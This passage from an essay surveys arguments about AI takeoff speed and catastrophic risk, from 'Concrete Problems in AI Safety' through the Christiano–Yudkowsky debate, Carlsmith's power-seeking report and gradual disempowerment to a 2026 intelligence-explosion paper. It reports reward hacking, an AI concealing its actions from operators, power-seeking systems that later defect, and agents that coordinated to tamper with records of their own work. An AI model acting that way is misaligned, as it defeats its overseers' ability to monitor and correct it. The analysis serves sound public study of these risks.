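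According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants within days, on 15 January. That was more than the seven groups in Open Philanthropy's 2014 survey spent in a year.

### Accidents in ordinary machine learning

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which gave machine-learning researchers something to work on. Steinhardt and Christiano were among the authors, so three of the six had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013. They defined an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of problem:

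- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: its makers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: its owner can't check every decision, but it still has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep a lost phone.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new ways of mopping, but not with a wet mop in an electrical socket.
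- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The last problem is a small version of the change in context that Yudkowsky described, and Lenat had already seen reward hacking in Eurisko, when one heuristic took credit for other heuristics' discoveries. But none of the five problems requires a machine smarter than its owner. Amodei and his colleagues thought that extreme scenarios tended to make discussion of accidents speculative and imprecise, and that people could discuss accidents productively without them.

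This made experiments possible, and much of today's safety research grew out of it. But it is incomplete as an argument for catastrophe, because the owner of a robot that breaks vases will notice and get it fixed. An argument that such faults could ruin the future must also explain why people would fail to notice them or be unable to fix them. In 2013 the explanation was speed, while later arguments rely on other explanations.

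### Gradual but still fast

Christiano came to think that the takeoff itself would be gradual. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. At the usual growth rate of about 3%, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, which no large economy has ever sustained.

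Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse one would have almost as much effect on the world, so companies would be using AI heavily, and governments would probably be alarmed, well before superintelligence. He regarded nuclear weapons as the main exception to this pattern in the history of technology. He did not think the jump from chimpanzees to humans was a good counterexample, because evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can.

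Christiano's slow takeoff still includes recursive self-improvement. In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. He rejected the idea that this could begin suddenly, with a system that had been useless shortly before.

His two kinds of takeoff are also closer together than their names suggest. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, considers a simple case where AI can replace human workers, so total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. If AI's output triples every year, the total grows from 2 units to 4 in the year after AI matches human output, which is its first one-year doubling. The total had already doubled from about 1 to 2 over the previous four years, as AI's output rose from almost nothing to 1, so the takeoff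 counts as slow. If AI's output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling comes before any four-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as fast. Yet AI would still need three years to go from 1% of human output to ten times human output, which is slow by the older standard of days to months. The commenter also raises the estimated chance of a fast takeoff, in this economic sense, from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

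### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in September 2021 and then debated it with Christiano in an online chat. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* summarizes Christiano as expecting the world to look strange already by the time AGI arrives, and Yudkowsky as expecting a sudden phase change.

Yudkowsky accepted that there is always a slightly worse version, but denied that it has nearly the same effect. He again gave the example of chimpanzees, which have not come close to reaching the Moon. Nobody built a forerunner of Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. A nuclear reactor with a multiplication factor of 1.001 is almost the same machine as one with a factor of 0.999, but its chain reaction grows exponentially instead of dying out.

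He added a reason specific to AI. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything. A small gain in ability could therefore produce a large change in behaviour with little warning.

He also doubted that moderately powerful AI would show up in economic statistics. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the delay was bureaucracy. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone died. He thought everyone would die even if the gradual version turned out to be right.

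Christiano complained that this view seemed to predict nothing unusual before the end, so no one could test it. He and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their probabilities differed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, at least once from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

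In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A few commenters on Christiano's post argued about whether this met every formal condition, but Yudkowsky's forecast was clearly the better one. In principle, someone who had trusted the two men equally should then have trusted Yudkowsky twice as much on such questions, because he had given the result twice the probability. If no AI had won gold, that person should have trusted Christiano more, but only by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano later agreed that it was reasonable to adjust much less, because neither of them had thought hard about the question.

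However, the result is weak evidence about takeoff. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI had solved before, and that the sixth was far harder. The models had become more reliable but showed no sign of a sudden new ability. Christiano had also said in advance that a gold medal would mainly make him expect powerful AI sooner. The bet was therefore mostly about early arrival and fast year-on-year progress.

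Christiano's predictions about matters closer to takeoff have a mixed record. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, to greatly speed up programming long before any catastrophe, and this is roughly what happened. He also expected companies to invest enormous sums in AI before it became dangerous, which seemed incompatible with Yudkowsky's model. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are now investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But Christiano was badly wrong in predicting that Nvidia would lose its lead in AI chips.

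Yudkowsky's predictions about the wider economy have held up better so far. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That is close to Christiano's first milestone, although at one company and not across the whole field. World output is still growing at an ordinary rate. This doesn't refute Christiano, because his four-year doubling could still come first, but AI research is already speeding up and the visibly transformed economy he described has not yet arrived.

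### Catastrophe without an explosion

In a March 2019 post called "What failure looks like", Christiano described two ways people could lose control without a sudden takeoff. In the first, AI gets very good at whatever people can measure. Companies and governments use it to raise profits, reported satisfaction or the number of solved crimes, and these measures drift away from what people want, such as a good life or safe streets. Because AI also gets better at persuading people that all is well, they gradually lose the ability to change course. In the second, training sometimes produces systems that seek influence, because such systems perform well in tests. They spread through the economy and behave well until a war, disaster or accident makes so many of them fail or defect at once that people can't recover.

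Neither story depends on an intelligence explosion. Both require people to hand over much of the world's work to AI first, and a very fast takeoff would leave less time for that. Christiano thought that in that case the same problems would appear inside one AI company instead. The weak part of the first story is its assumption that people will not switch to better measures once the old ones stop working, since people sometimes do so today.

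Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, broke down the danger from power-seeking AI into six steps. In his 2021 report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", he estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming that the previous ones had happened:

1. People can afford to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
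3. Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of them seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. Losing control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Yudkowsky criticized Christiano's five claims on the grounds that a long list of necessary steps makes almost anything look improbable, and the same criticism applies here. Carlsmith did not assume a fast takeoff or a single dominant AI, though he thought either would increase the risk. Speed matters most at the fifth step, because small disasters give people a reason to act before a large one, if there is time between them.

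"Gradual Disempowerment", by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (January 2025), departs furthest from the 2013 argument. In their account, no AI has to plot against anyone. Governments look after citizens partly because they need taxes, labour and soldiers from them, and companies serve people because people earn and spend money. If AI does the work, these institutions can prosper without ordinary people and may stop serving them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would resemble one funded by oil. Any country that keeps people in charge on principle may fall behind the others.

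Good anticipated this argument in 1970 when he described a machine that gives sensible advice until nobody can switch it off. Slow progress offers little protection against this danger, since each step looks reasonable when people take it. But slow change gives voters decades to object while they still have votes, and AI advisers that really served their users might warn them. Kulveit and his colleagues answer that people will find it hardest to use their influence just when they are losing it. That is plausible, but there is much less evidence for such a self-reinforcing decline than for AI agents sometimes breaking rules.

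Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies train AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can choose what the systems will end up wanting, and that a superintelligence with slightly strange wants would have no use for people. Their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, which is one way to get a superintelligence, but it does require a gap between the systems that people can safely test and the first one that could kill everybody if it tried. Methods that worked before the gap have to work after it on the first attempt. This is the old problem of context change, except that the change doesn't have to happen in a week. If capability grows in small steps, though, the last safe system is very similar to the first dangerous one, which weakens the case for a single fatal attempt.

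The simplest later argument concerns misuse. A person who wants to release an engineered virus needs a model that knows enough biology, but the model can be perfectly obedient and doesn't have to improve itself. Speed matters because it affects whether the weapon or the defence arrives first. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses copy and spread themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one patient at a time. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly digital and might keep pace.

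| Argument | Does it need an intelligence explosion? | What slower progress would change |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's single dominant AI | Yes, or some other source of a huge lead | Rivals could keep up, so one AI would find it harder to take over |
| Christiano's two failures | No | People could correct bad measures, if they noticed in time |
| Carlsmith's power-seeking AI | No | Small disasters would be more likely to come before a large one |
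| Gradual disempowerment | No | People would have longer to build new institutions, but might feel less urgency |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No, but it needs a dangerous gap in ability | Little, in their view |
| Misuse | No | Defences would have more time to catch up |

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a careful case against all of these arguments in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, over decades, with people in control throughout.

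Narayanan and Kapoor separate the methods of AI from the products built on them and from the use of those products. Methods can improve very quickly, but organisations adopt them only as fast as people can adapt, especially where mistakes can kill. Electric motors were available for decades before factory owners gained much from them, because the owners first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. People have always used tools to become more powerful, and they can use AI to supervise other AI. For safety, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on familiar engineering, such as audits, fail-safes, monitoring and giving each system no more access than it needs. They prefer making society resilient to attacks and accidents to restricting powerful models to a few people.

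Much of this has held up well. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected but has still had little visible effect on overall economic growth, as their distinction between AI methods and the use of those methods would predict. Their reasoning is also a good answer to anyone who infers directly from a machine's intelligence that it would take over the world.

The essay is less convincing about AI companies. They can use a new model the same day, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Anthropic's code went from mostly human-written to mostly AI-written in little more than a year. If recursive self-improvement happens, it will probably happen at these companies, where the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe are shortest. Those delays would still slow the resulting AI's effects elsewhere, at least while it had to work through people and institutions. An AI that broke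 into computers or persuaded officials would avoid some of them. Slow adoption also does not rule out gradual disempowerment, which assumes that people adopt AI willingly.

### The warning of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan and colleagues, 28 September 2026) brought the intelligence explosion back to the centre of the discussion. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Horvitz, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity.

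The list of names matters because some of the people on it had been doubtful. In 2009 Horvitz's panel reported general scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and Bengio was still raising the wall of complexity as an objection in 2015. Pachocki and Clark have seen evidence that outsiders have not. They also work for companies that benefit when people think AI is about to become immensely powerful, although the paper calls for rules that would constrain those companies.

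Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances "into months or less". The definition concerns only pace, so it does not require infinite growth or, as Good's did, a machine that surpasses people at everything. They concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone, since a company can use better software at once, while new chip factories take years to build.

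They describe three risks:

- AI outpaces society. Dangers such as biological attacks, mass unemployment and loss of control arrive sooner, so people have less time to avoid them or adapt.
- People lose oversight. As they do less of the research, they lose the chance and the skill to find faults, and an AI with bad goals could corrupt the training of its successors.
- Checks on power fail. Courts, voters, rival companies and rival states restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A government that has automated its work also needs fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

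They give a real example of the second risk, the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents security tests to do separately, but the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies.

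Chan and colleagues admit a good deal of uncertainty. Their estimates of the returns to research effort have wide margins, and the evidence on computing power is mixed. The mathematical models come from industries that grew by a few percent a year and may not apply to an explosion. Training data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but checking an answer in biology may require a slow and expensive experiment. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, and it might help people adapt. Chan and colleagues think AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though it is probably getting close.

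The later arguments that depend on speed share the core of the 2013 argument. They include the feedback loop from Good's 1965 paper, the expectation that competition will push companies forward, and the call for governments to prepare in advance because laws and safeguards take years to establish. But the first premise now rests on measurements, and the second on estimates that could be wrong.

The paper's arguments drop most of the old theory of goals. They do not depend on the claims that almost any goal leads a machine to seize resources or that a small error in its values would ruin everything, nor do they require anyone to prove theorems about a program that rewrites itself. Millions of AI systems doing research in a company's data centres replace the lone seed AI. An obedient AI in the hands of a would-be dictator, which got little attention in 2013, is now one of the three main risks.

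The argument also depends less on an explosion than it used to. Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to bring forward dangers that might arise anyway at the present pace of progress. The argument in *Superintelligence* required one system to get far ahead of all the others, but their first risk requires only that a few years' worth of progress arrives before governments have finished responding to the previous few years' worth. The philosophical paper *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that a shorter burst of self-improvement, large enough to matter for safety, is credible.
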